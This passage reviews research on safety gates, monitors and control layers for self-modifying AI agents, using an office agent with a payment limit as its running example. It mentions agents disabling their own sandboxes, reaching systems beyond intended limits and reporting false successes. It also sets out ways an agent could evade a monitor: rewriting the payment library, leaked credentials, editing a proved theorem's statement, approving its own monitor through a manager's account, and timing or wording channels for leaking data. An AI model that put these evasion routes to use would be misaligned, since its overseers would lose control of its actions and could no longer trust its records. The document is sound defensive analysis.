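A gate that makes rare mistakes may be good enough for one rewrite and inadequate for a million. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, asks whether the total risk can stay bounded while an agent goes on improving forever. Two rates describe the gate's nth decision:

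- The false acceptance rate, δ_n, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe.
- The true acceptance rate, TPR_n, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is safe.

Scrivens wants the sum of the δ_n to be finite, which leaves a chance that the agent never installs an unsafe change. The sum of the TPR_n should be infinite, because otherwise the agent eventually stops improving.

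The gates in question are classifiers. Each one reduces a proposed change to a few measurements, called features, and decides from those. Let P⁺ be the distribution of the features among safe changes and P⁻ their distribution among unsafe ones. Scrivens assumes that the two overlap, so that any range of feature values that safe changes produce with positive probability can also come from unsafe ones. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, and let r(x) say how many times more likely the value x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Then

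δ = ∫_A dP⁻ and TPR = ∫_A r dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by separate integrals of its factors. Applied to TPR, for any α greater than 1, it gives

TPR ≤ (∫ r^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · δ^(1 − 1/α) = C · δ^β.

Here β = 1 − 1/α, and C depends on the two distributions but not on the gate. If C is finite, a gate's true acceptance rate approaches zero as its false acceptance rate does.

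Suppose the feature is a single number that follows one bell curve among safe changes and another among unsafe ones, with equal widths and averages one standard deviation apart, a distance Scrivens calls the separation. With α = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. If the gate's false acceptance rate falls as 1/n², its true acceptance rate on the nth rewrite is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10 over infinitely many rewrites, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average.

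The same argument works for any false acceptance rate that shrinks like 1/n^p with p greater than 1, as long as C is finite for a large enough α. It also assumes that the two distributions stay the same from one rewrite to the next, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from its rejections. Scrivens extends the result to changing distributions under stronger conditions, and lists several cases that it doesn't cover or in which it matters little:

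- The risk shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n). Its sum is still finite, but the bounds on the true acceptance rates may add up to infinity, and the best classifier may meet both conditions.
- The features separate safe changes from unsafe ones perfectly.
- The changes come from a discrete set. Scrivens argues that overlap is unavoidable only for continuous parameters such as weights.
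- Every change that the agent can make is safe, perhaps because somebody restricted the changes beforehand.
- The agent makes only about 100 rewrites and the operator tolerates a fair amount of risk.

Edits to instructions and code are discrete, so the office agent's rewrites may fall under the third exception. A particular gate could still be unable to distinguish safe edits from unsafe ones, but someone would have to show that this is the case.

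For a finite number of rewrites, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier can achieve with bell-shaped features. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With N rewrites, a total risk budget B (the sum of the false acceptance rates) and separation s, the best policy is to spend the budget evenly. The ceiling on the sum of the true acceptance rates is

U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s).

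Dividing a budget of 1 across a million rewrites gives each a false acceptance rate of one in a million. With a separation of 1, the gate accepts a safe rewrite with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.000001) + 1) ≈ Φ(−3.75), or about 0.000087. If all million proposals were safe, it would accept about 87 of them.

The companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measured much smaller separations, between 0.059 and 0.091, in three physical control systems. The formula then gives the following ceilings for the same million rewrites and the same budget:

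| Separation | Most safe changes accepted, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.059 | 1.34 |
| 0.091 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 4.75 | 500,000 |

At a separation of zero, the gate does no better than accepting one change in a million at random, and at the measured separations it does hardly better. A budget of 1 isn't especially safe either, because if all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would have about a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. Cutting the budget to 0.05 would lower the ceiling at separation 1 from 87 to about 8.

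The measured values are evidence that the features in those three systems carried almost no information about safety. An auditor with a much better feature would have a much higher ceiling, as the last row shows.

### Is a verifier different from a classifier?

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with verifiers, which accept a change only if they can prove that it is safe. The example is a gate that measures how far a change moves the agent's weights from θ₀, a version already found safe with margin m. If the relevant behaviour changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is a Lipschitz constant), then for any version closer to θ₀ than r = m/L, the behaviour changes by less than m, so the version is safe. The gate accepts these versions and rejects all others.

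Scrivens estimates that such a gate could accept 500,000 of a million safe changes with no false acceptances, while the classifier could accept only 87. The 500,000 figure assumes that half of all safe changes fall inside the ball.

In a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, only 147,456 added weights could change. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the starting value. All 50 sampled versions inside the ball were safe, and the gate would accept an estimated 35.2 per cent of safe changes.

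The zero error rate depends on L being large enough. Scrivens estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by a safety factor of five, which doesn't rule out a steeper change in an untested direction. Without the assumption that L is large enough, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent.

The published margin m was 16.31 and L was 0.168, which gives a radius m/L of about 97. The experiment used a radius of only 2.53 because Scrivens capped it at half the size of the starting weights. With such a small ball, the 50 successes are less surprising. Eight of 100 sampled versions outside the ball were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within a distance of 97, the estimated L is too small there, and a check using the uncapped radius would have approved an unsafe version.

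For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates L from the system's equations, so the zero error rate doesn't rest on an estimate. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, with about seven billion parameters, the corresponding calculation allows only about two training steps before the gate needs a new centre that somebody has found safe. The companion preprint reports 42 moves to a new centre in 200 steps of training a model of this size, with no detected violations, but again with estimated constants. Scrivens adds that this experiment tests the geometry and doesn't show that the safety measure is adequate. For example, a model could predict text as well as before and still pay the blocked account.

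The ball check avoids the limit on the classifier only because it uses different information. It is still a rule that accepts or rejects, and according to Scrivens, the bound applies to any such rule. The classifier uses a few features, which may be the same for a safe and an unsafe version. The ball check uses all the weights. With a fixed definition of safety, each setting of the weights is either safe or unsafe, so safe and unsafe versions don't overlap at that level. If they did, the ball check would be impossible too, because any region with no chance of containing an unsafe version would have no chance of containing a safe one.

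A classifier whose only feature is the distance from θ₀, and which accepts values below r, would make the same decisions as the verifier. The preprint reports that 18 kinds of classifier, including some that fitted their training data perfectly, failed on one 240-parameter controller, but this doesn't show that a classifier with the right feature must fail.

A difference remains in how the auditor comes to trust the gate. Labelled examples alone can't establish that a region of weights contains no unsafe version. That requires an argument covering every point in the region, such as one based on a valid Lipschitz constant, and the same argument would also justify the classifier.

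### Spending an error budget

A gate can also gather more evidence as the number of rewrites grows. Wu and colleagues fix the total probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, say at 5 per cent, and divide it among all the decisions the gate will make. One way is to allow the kth decision an error probability of

α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

This gives 2.5 per cent to the first decision, 0.83 per cent to the second and 0.045 per cent to the tenth. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum stays below 5 per cent after any finite number of decisions and approaches 5 per cent as the number grows. The probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 5 per cent over the agent's whole life.

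The gate must freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and set aside the test's share of the budget, before it draws fresh test cases and compares the two versions. If the agent could see the test cases and then adjust its proposal, the stated error probability would no longer be correct. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share of the budget.

As the shares shrink, good changes become less likely to pass. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 observations per test, a change with a modest real benefit passes 29 per cent of the time at an error level of 5 per cent, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the level allotted to the tenth decision. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from each test is limited, the expected total number of acceptances is finite. As in Scrivens's result, limiting the chance of accepting bad changes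 also limits the chance of accepting good ones, though Wu and colleagues' bound is a fixed multiple of α_k and Scrivens's is a multiple of a power of δ_n.

The operator can avoid that limit by collecting more evidence for each decision, and the amount needed grows slowly as decisions accumulate. Suppose a rewrite raises the office agent's success rate by ten percentage points and the operator wants a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 paired test tasks are enough for the first decision, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth. If the rewrite raised the success rate by only one point, the operator would need 100 times as many tasks.

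Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds on a small numerical problem. A gate that relied on a quick eight-task check accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the sequences. The gate with an error budget accepted no such changes and ended with slightly better performance, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that tested every change at the 5 per cent level, with no overall budget, also accepted none, with fewer comparisons than the error-budget gate.

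In simulations where most real gains were small, the budget reduced the share of sequences with an error from about 4 per cent to under 0.2 per cent. It also reduced the improvements accepted per sequence from 1.3 to 0.3, and nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. In the one test on a trained image classifier, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected the next change, whose apparent gain disappeared on fresh draws.

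An average improvement can hide losses on tasks the agent used to do well. Cai and colleagues therefore require a minimum gain from tasks the agent was failing and limit the average change on the others. If the estimates are accurate and the operator's tasks stay the same, the guaranteed gains add up over successive rewrites, and so do the probabilities of error.

This rule stops working when the agent becomes good enough. Suppose it allows an average change of five percentage points on tasks the agent already handles, and the agent succeeds on 97 per cent of all tasks. Fixing every remaining failure would add three points, but the rule sets aside almost five for possible losses, so no rewrite can pass. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that measures each candidate's own losses, which allows further progress but requires more testing.

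A rewrite may also change which tasks the agent receives. An office agent that becomes better at foreign invoices will probably receive more of them, which would make the old test set less representative of its work. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) combines an error budget with a correction for such shifts, but says there is no proof that the combination is safe when the agent chooses what to propose.

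*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies another way successful rewrites can undermine later ones. An agent may improve its immediate results by making its model more flexible, until the model can fit almost any data and its past performance is a poor guide to new cases. Learning theory measures this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if a fixed cap limits the VC dimension of every model family its rewrites can reach. Their gate accepts a rewrite only if it clearly improves results on held-out data and stays within such a cap. In one experiment, the capped agent ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for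 the uncapped agent. Because the guarantee covers every possible source of data, an agent that exceeds the cap may still do well on the data it actually meets.

Most of these gates certify average performance, which is a poor guide to rare violations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version of the office agent pays the blocked account in fewer than one task in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 test tasks with no such payment. The tests would also have to resemble the agent's real work, and the agent would have to behave the same way in both. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit the size of a catastrophic loss.

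The error budget must also be tracked across rewrites. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the budget has been used outside the part of the system that the agent may change, and they require that a restart never reset that record. Certificates issued under the old evaluator do not authorise a change to the evaluator itself, which needs a separate justification.

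## Whether the monitor can be kept out of the agent's reach

A monitor can hold a self-modifying agent to its contract because the proof assumes nothing about the agent's code. The proof does assume that every payment passes through the monitor. Suppose the office agent sends payments through a software library, and the monitor is a function inside that library. If the agent replaces the library with a faster one, nothing checks the 2,000-euro limit anymore, even though the agent wasn't trying to evade the monitor.

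### What every rewrite has to preserve

David and colleagues show that an installation stays safe if it starts safe and changes only through contract-preserving rules. To conclude that it also keeps its contract C, they need Safe(G) to imply that every trace the installation can produce from state G satisfies C. For the office agent, G would include its tools, its helpers and the monitor, and the system's builder has to specify Safe(G).

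David and colleagues call this "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee". That description is fair, because the theorem gives a builder no method for making the start safe, the rules contract-preserving or the link true.

Whether a rewrite preserves safety depends largely on where the monitor is. The office agent's operator might put it in the payment library, or in a separate program that alone holds the credentials for the payment service:

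| Rewrite | Monitor in the agent's payment library | Monitor in a separate program with the only credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the planner | Limit still enforced | Limit still enforced |
| Replace the payment library | Limit may be lost | Limit still enforced |
| Start a helper with its own payment library | Limit may be lost | Limit still enforced |
| Add a tool that uses a leaked copy of the credentials | Limit lost | Limit lost |

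In the worked model, "safe" means only that mediation is on, and a single flag records whether it is. The theorem about the monitor then links this definition of safety to behaviour. A rule preserves safety if it does not change the flag.

In a real installation, mediation depends on file permissions, running processes, stored passwords and network routes all being set correctly, rather than on such a flag. David and colleagues list the monitor's placement, sandboxing and routing among the things a builder's definition of "safe" would have to cover. They add that any tool the agent acquires must run in a sandbox that preserves mediation, because a tool that could load code into the operating system's kernel, for example, could bypass the monitor.

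If the agent can install any program and run it with administrator rights, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite preserves safety. The builder can avoid this problem by giving the program no rights over the monitor or its connections, and then checking those rights instead of the program itself.

### Four places to draw the line

Four systems described in 2026 preprints let an agent change much of itself while some components stay fixed. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime from Amazon for agents that write their own tools. Exo (Krentsel and colleagues) lets an agent replace its harness during a task. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent write new standing instructions for itself after a failure. *Self-Modifying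 Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves a theorem-proving agent.

| System | The agent may change | The agent may not change | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | Its tools, its reactions to events, its own copy of its instructions | Its grant of authority, its log, human approvals | Properties of individual checks | Task success, cost of review |
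| Exo | Its tools, prompts, use of memory and way of improving itself | Execution history, stored credentials, the check on replacements | Preservation of history, in a model | Cost, time, task success |
| Self-Healing Harness | Rules in ordinary language | The evaluator, gate, test cases and record of approvals | No formal result | Rejected rules, task success, cost |
| Lean prover | Its workflow, prompts, tools and the code that makes further changes | Lean verification, scoring, management of the benchmark | Nothing about the system, though Lean checks every solved theorem | Share of new problems solved |

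The fixed parts do different jobs, so an auditor has to know what each one checks. L3M limits what an agent can do to files, networks and other programs, which is close to enforcing a contract on effects. Exo's fixed parts preserve the record and control which program runs. If the office agent ran on Exo and rewrote its planner, it could still overspend unless someone had put a spending monitor in the protected layer.

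### Authority the agent cannot give itself

In an ordinary program, any code can ask the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. In L3M, each of these operations requires a capability token, a value that only one module of the runtime can create and that carries its own limits. A file token names the directories the agent may write to, and a network token names the computers it may contact. When an agent starts, the runtime creates tokens only for the authority in the agent's grant.

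Under this system, the office agent could write itself a new tool, such as one that reads every invoice in the project folder and adds up the amounts. It would write the tool in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The tool's type lists the kinds of access it needs. The runtime checks the form of the code before processing it, because processing Lean source can itself run code. It then checks that the tool uses only the kinds of access it declared. The tool receives tokens that the agent already holds. The tool may make the agent far more capable, but it cannot contact any computer that the agent could not contact before.

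An agent can pass authority to a helper, but no more than it has, and it can't grant any to itself. The runtime refuses a request that exceeds these limits instead of reducing it to what is allowed. Hidden text in an invoice might cause the model to request more authority, but the request can't change the grant, which is stored where the agent cannot write.

Eisenach and colleagues prove these rules about grants in Lean. In doing so, they found that a helper's authority can extend beyond the stored grant of the agent at the top, even one level down, because a helper legitimately gets access to its parent's own working branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The theorem therefore limits helpers at every level to the top agent's stored grant plus each ancestor's branches and mail permissions. It doesn't cover authority that a person grants later.

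L3M also ties human approval to exact content, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless version of a file and run a different one. A Makefile is a file of commands for building software, and running one can do almost anything. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it. The approval stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of the Makefile, the files it includes by name, and the scripts it calls. If the agent changes a single character in any of them, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the runtime refuses to run the Makefile until a person approves it again. The agent also can't supply arguments when the approved Makefile runs.

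The same method would work for an update to the office agent's monitor, but a hash shows only which bytes the person approved, not whether the person understood them. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve about 93 per cent of its permission requests. L3M therefore sends doubtful actions to a second model and asks a person only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange.

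### Separate programs and forbidden files

In Exo, the agent can edit the source code of its own harness with the tools it uses for any other work. The edited code takes effect only if a guardian, a separate program, activates it at the agent's request. If the guardian rejects the new code, the old harness keeps running. The default guardian checks only that the new code builds, meaning that it turns into a runnable program without errors. It would therefore accept a new version of an office agent that builds correctly but ignores every invoice.

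The Self-Healing Harness protects its checks by limiting the agent's tools. The agent writes a rule such as "check the path before deleting a file", and an outside program decides whether the rule becomes permanent. The agent has no tool for editing that program, the evaluator or the test cases. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't hostile, and they offer no defence against one that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere else. A proposed rule also applies while the harness is testing it. If the office agent wrote itself a rule to pay every invoice on arrival, it might follow the rule for several sessions before the program rejected it, so the operator would still need a monitor on the payments.

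Li and colleagues plan for an agent that might report false successes. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of its workspace, and the fixed program that scores it never loads that code. When the agent returns a proof, the fixed program ignores the agent's report and uses Lean to check the proof against the original theorem. The program also rejects proofs that contain top-level commands, which the agent could use to substitute an easier theorem, or Lean's placeholders for unfinished steps. If the agent alters a protected file, the system restores the file or rejects the change, and records the attempt.

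This arrangement works particularly well for mathematics because Lean can check a proof without any information about how the agent found it. It also suits a spending limit, since the monitor only has to add up payments. But no fixed program can reliably check a rule like "Pay only for things the project needs", however well the operator protects the program.

### What the proofs leave open

Each L3M theorem concerns one check in the running code. No theorem covers a whole session, and Eisenach and colleagues say they have argued, not proved, that the checks together confine the agent. The rule that only one module can create a token depends on a program that inspects the code at every build. Nobody has proved that this program catches every violation, or that malicious Lean source can't affect the computer while the runtime loads it. The trusted base includes the Lean compiler, six small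 C files, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the model provider's interface.

The grant also has an option called "wild", which gives an agent a command line outside any sandbox. With that option, the agent can reach its own grant and the ledger of all grants with one command, and only the review step can prevent it. So the induction over rewrites applies to L3M only if the people who set it up leave the option off.

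Krentsel and colleagues prove that Exo's history survives any sequence of rewrites, and their proof has the same form as the one by David and colleagues. It assumes that the history starts intact, that every operation on it goes through the protected mechanism, and that each permitted operation keeps the earlier records. They also show that if the guardian accepts only programs with a given property, every program has that property when it is installed. The default guardian requires only that the program builds, so the result is correct but guarantees very little. A stricter guardian would strengthen the guarantee but would have all the difficulties that gates have.

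The proof applies to a model of Exo, and some versions of the real software don't match that model. Krentsel and colleagues note that the configuration for developers leaves most files writable and does not enforce the restrictions. Someone who deployed that version after trying it out would not have the guarantee. Protecting the monitor also doesn't keep the agent running. If a new harness freezes, a separate program has to stop it and start an older one.

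Exo's core runtime, which contains the protected mechanisms, is also large, with about 20,000 lines of code compared with about 1,000 for the harness that the agent starts with. The runtime is much smaller than the operating system that worried Anderson's panel in 1972, but it is still hard to analyse completely, and a flaw in any part that the guarantee relies on could undo the guarantee.

Isolation can fail in practice too. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the limits their developers had intended. Eisenach and colleagues also cite earlier work in which self-improving programs disabled their own sandboxes.

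An operator can't learn from any of this how often isolation would fail in L3M, Exo or the Self-Healing Harness. Eisenach and colleagues write that their experiments add nothing to the guarantees. Krentsel and colleagues measured cost and success on ordinary tasks, and Tayebati and colleagues assumed a cooperative agent. A useful trial would give a capable agent a reason to get past the monitor and plenty of time to try. Anderson's objection to such trials would still apply, because a team that fails to break in hasn't shown that nobody can.

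### What the agent loses

An agent cannot improve a component that it cannot change, so every addition to the protected layer may limit how much the agent can improve. Eisenach and colleagues come closest to measuring how much performance an agent loses when its authority is limited. They chose 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and gave each configuration three attempts at every task with the same model. They mainly compare L3M with a shell, which can run arbitrary commands, to L3M with only tools whose effects the runtime can undo or whose reach a token limits.

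| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a reviewed shell, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% |
| L3M with a reviewed shell, unresolved disputes rejected | 43.2% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of what the shell achieves is possible without it. That is true of tasks solved at least once, but the number of successful attempts drops from 34 to 18, or by nearly half, without the shell. Self-written tools added 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37. Review made no significant difference to success but added about 2.6 model calls per command examined. The gap between Claude Code and L3M is harder to interpret, because nobody had tuned L3M's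 instructions and Claude Code's shell had access to the network.

The results for Exo show how much an agent can gain by changing the parts that remain open to it. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with a version that started from the same harness but could not edit itself. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, each version practised on 50 tasks with feedback and then attempted 100 new variants. The researchers repeated this three times. Both versions solved 96.9 per cent of the new tasks, but the self-editing version spent $0.141 per task on its model, compared with $0.359 for the other. Its total cost, including practice, was 43 per cent lower.

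Two other comparisons had similar results. After 21 practice incidents on a benchmark of faults in running services, Exo's median time to diagnose 20 new ones was 53 seconds, against 81 for the fixed harness. In five runs through a series of 19 programming issues, both versions resolved every issue, and Exo's model cost was 14 per cent lower. On all three benchmarks, self-editing reduced time or cost without noticeably improving the success rate.

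Krentsel and colleagues also ran Exo against two other agent harnesses, Codex and Pi, in an online role-playing game. Exo reached the combat goal for $3.71, while the others spent $7.26 and $7.95, but each harness ran only once. Self-editing didn't save money on game quests that had little in common. Exo cost $0.28 per point on these, compared with $0.24 and $0.21 for the others, because the agent spent money on tools that it rarely used again. With a much weaker model on AppWorld, the agent made few changes and didn't reuse the tools it had built.

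No version of Exo in these tests could also edit the protected layer. The experiments therefore show that an agent can improve a lot with that layer in place, but not how much it would have improved without it.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that agents improve less when one component, the set of practice problems, is frozen. They ran two versions of their prover for 15 generations, one with a frozen set of practice problems and one in which harder problems replaced those the agents had mastered. They then tested selected agents on 244 problems that neither version had practised on. The starting agent solved 12.7 per cent, the best agent from the frozen set 32.0 per cent, and the best from the changing set 45.1 per cent.

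Part of that difference may come from how they chose the agents. They tested several from the run with changing problems but only two from the other, and testing more agents raises the chance that one will score well. They also did only one run of each kind. Still, the result suggests a useful compromise, in which the agent's results influence which problems come next, but only through fixed rules. For example, the set could change only if the best agent solved more than 30 per cent of it, and a problem could be removed only if every agent in that generation had solved it. Lean's standard for a correct proof stayed the same throughout.

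### Why the agent should not control the gate

Giving the agent control of its own gate would avoid some of these drawbacks, but experiments by Tayebati and colleagues suggest what might go wrong, even if the agent isn't trying to cause harm. They compared an ordinary agent with the same agent inside their harness in 16 matched pairs of runs, using four models and three sets of tasks. The harness tests a new rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two sessions with results worth protecting. It accepts the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score falls by that much in any replayed session.

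In these replays the harness rejected 383 rules, 211 of which fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. An agent that judged each rule only by whether it fixed the original failure would have kept all 211. The number of harmful rules may be higher, because the harness replayed so few protected sessions.

The benefit to finished work is less certain. The average score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant by the researchers' test in only two. In those two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on 166 AppWorld tasks and from 0.669 to 0.701 on 114 retail tasks. The study lacks the most informative comparison, one in which the agent's rules took effect immediately and nothing else changed. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from letting the agent write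 rules at all.

On Terminal-Bench, the harness couldn't replay old sessions, so it monitored the next three sessions after each new rule, and it rejected no rules. Putting an evaluator out of the agent's reach therefore doesn't help if its test is too weak to reject anything.

The protection also raised model costs, including the cost of writing the rules, to 1.72 times those of the ordinary agent. Runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for the evaluator after every turn.

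### When the monitor needs an update

Protected components have faults like any other software. While developing their harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the language models acting as judges were marking the agent down for using the harness's own read-only tools. The judges criticised such calls in 14 per cent of a sample of their explanations, and clearer instructions reduced this to 0.17 per cent. In another set of tasks, the harness and the benchmark measured replay length in different units, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question.

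The agent could not correct either fault. If it had been able to rewrite the judges' instructions, it could have fixed the unfair marks, but it could also have told the judges to approve everything. The usual answer is to let the agent propose a repair that someone else must approve. Krentsel and colleagues suggest this for Exo, where an agent might contribute new tests, but changes to the standard for accepting a new harness would need independent approval. They leave such independent approvers to future work.

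In the theorem by David and colleagues, an update to the monitor can count as another change to the installation, so it must also preserve safety. A formal proof helps with this only if the statement being proved stays the same. Agents can improve L3M's own source code, and Eisenach and colleagues point out that the build will catch a change that breaks a theorem but not one that edits the theorem. For example, someone might have proved that the office agent's monitor keeps total spending to 2,000 euros. An agent trying to simplify the code could change the statement to say that each payment is at most 2,000 euros. The new proof would pass, but the company could lose any amount over many payments. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want a party other than the agent to control the statements, assumptions and tests.

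The changeover itself needs care, because the theorem moves from one state to the next in a single step and a real update takes time. An operator who wanted to replace the office agent's monitor after 1,700 euros of spending could do it like this:

1. Block new payments and wait until those already approved have either gone through or failed.
2. Install the new monitor, after checking that its bytes match the approved version.
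3. Copy the total of 1,700 euros into it.
4. Propose a test payment of 400 euros and confirm that the monitor refuses it.
5. Allow payments again.

If the operator skipped the first step, the agent might pay someone while no monitor was running. Without the third step, the new monitor would let the agent spend another 2,000 euros.

Updates to the contract raise similar problems. David and colleagues sketch an update request that would contain the current contract, the proposed change, its context and evidence that a machine can check, such as the operator's signature. They have not yet worked out the theory.

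The rules for approving updates may also need to change. An operator can protect them with further rules, but a person must be able to change the last set, so that person's account is part of the trusted base. If the office manager approves new monitors by e-mail and the office agent can send messages from the manager's account, the agent can approve a monitor of its own.

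## Whether the record shows that the contract was kept

Even if every payment and message passes through a monitor that the office agent can't reach, the monitor can check only what it observes. When the agent mails a summary to a client, David and colleagues' trace contains the address, the kind of effect and the declared flow of data, but not the text of the message.

### What two identical records can hide

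David and colleagues describe what a monitor sees with an observation function, obs, which takes an event and returns the attributes visible to the monitor. Let B be the set of traces that comply with some rule. They call B observable if the following holds for any two traces:

If obs(τ₁) = obs(τ₂), then τ₁ is in B exactly when τ₂ is in B.

A monitor enforces a rule if every trace it lets through complies and it never blocks any part of a sequence that already complies. Suppose two sequences, τ₁ and τ₂, look the same to the monitor, but only τ₁ complies. To enforce the rule, the monitor must let all of τ₁ through. Its decisions depend only on what it observes, so it also lets all of τ₂ through, and the agent breaks the rule. Therefore, no monitor can enforce a rule that isn't observable to it.

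The paper states a stronger result, that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is observable and a safety property. However, the theorem assumes both directions of this equivalence, and the user has to prove them for a particular monitor, so it is more a checklist than a guarantee. The short argument above needs no such assumptions. It also applies to an auditor who reads the record a year later, because two identical records must get the same verdict.

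The most obvious gap is that events do not record the contents of messages. The office agent may send project data to the client, but suppose the project folder also contains the price the company pays its supplier, which the client must not learn. A summary that includes the price produces the same event as one that leaves it out, a message to an approved address with the declared flow "project data to the client", so the monitor allows both. The web-testing contract in the paper has a similar gap. Its events contain the server and the method but not the path, so a request for a site's list of users and a request for its administration page can produce the same event.

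The operator could also record the text, which makes the observation function finer, but then somebody has to decide whether the text reveals the price. That is easy if the agent writes "1,400 euros" and harder if it writes that the company's margin is a little over a third. An agent could also hide the figure in its choice of words.

Another option is to label messages by what the agent has already read. Once the agent opened the price list, the monitor would block every later message, including harmless ones. The label must come from software that the agent cannot change. If the agent's own mail library declares the flows, the agent could remove the declaration by rewriting the library, and the disclosure test would pass because it had nothing to check.

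Timing can carry information too. Each event has a time, but the contract does not test the intervals between events. An agent that sends ten messages, each either immediately or a minute late, can pass on ten binary digits, which is enough to identify one price in a list of 1,024. A fixed sending schedule would prevent this, but a monitor that can only allow or block events cannot impose one.

An honest mistake and a deliberate theft may also leave the same trace, so an operator can't usefully write a contract about intent. The contract has to describe the unwanted effect instead, such as a payment to a supplier that isn't on an approved list.

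An agent that is about to send its final report leaves the same record as one that never will. Once a deadline has passed, the report's absence from the log shows that the agent broke the contract only if the log would have contained the report had the agent sent it.

### Drift that breaks no rule

A change in behaviour can be visible in the trace and go unnoticed because no rule covers it. Suppose that when the operator approved the office agent, 75 per cent of its actions were reading files, 20 per cent were sending messages and 5 per cent were making payments. After a year of rewrites, the shares are 15, 75 and 10 per cent. Every message still goes to an approved address, and every payment is still within the budget.

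In the preprint *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) claims that enforcement cannot detect this kind of drift, however good the rules are. Let A₀ be the set of action sequences that fit the constraints, starting context and chain of delegation in place at admission, when the operator authorised the agent. Let g(τ) be 1 if the trace τ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The main assumption, Local Observability, is that g depends only on tests of individual actions, such as whether a tool is forbidden. Fernandez's theorem is that no function of g(τ) determines whether τ belongs to A₀.

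The proof requires two traces without violations, one inside A₀ and one outside it. Since g is 0 for both, any function of g has the same value for both. This is the earlier argument about identical records, applied to a record of a single bit.

Such a pair doesn't always exist. Fernandez requires only that A₀ include some traces and exclude others. If A₀ were the set of traces with no forbidden action, g would identify it perfectly. The proof works only if A₀ also limits the trajectory as a whole, for example the share of actions that are messages. Fernandez clearly intends A₀ to include such limits, but the theorem doesn't require them.

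The theorem also concerns only the alarm bit. The trace lists every action, and a monitor could enforce a rule about proportions by refusing a message whenever 30 of the last 100 actions were messages. The budget test of David and colleagues does not satisfy Local Observability, because it depends on the total of all earlier payments, although Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author does. The theorem shows that an auditor who keeps only the alarms cannot find the drift later, which is a good reason to keep the trace.

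The proposed remedy is the Invariant Measurement Layer. It takes a snapshot of the agent's first 50 actions, recording how often the agent used each tool and how deeply it delegated tasks to other agents. It then calculates a score from later behaviour:

D̂ = 0.40 · D_t + 0.35 · D_c + 0.25 · D_l

- D_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the present tool frequencies and those in the snapshot. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common.
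- D_c is the average risk of the agent's actions, on a scale that somebody set in advance.
- D_l measures how far the average depth of delegation has moved from the snapshot, up to a maximum of 1.

For the office agent's shift towards messages, D_t is about 0.29. The risk term doesn't measure change, so with the tool frequencies and risk values in Fernandez's simulation, an agent that never changed would still score about 0.08 from it.

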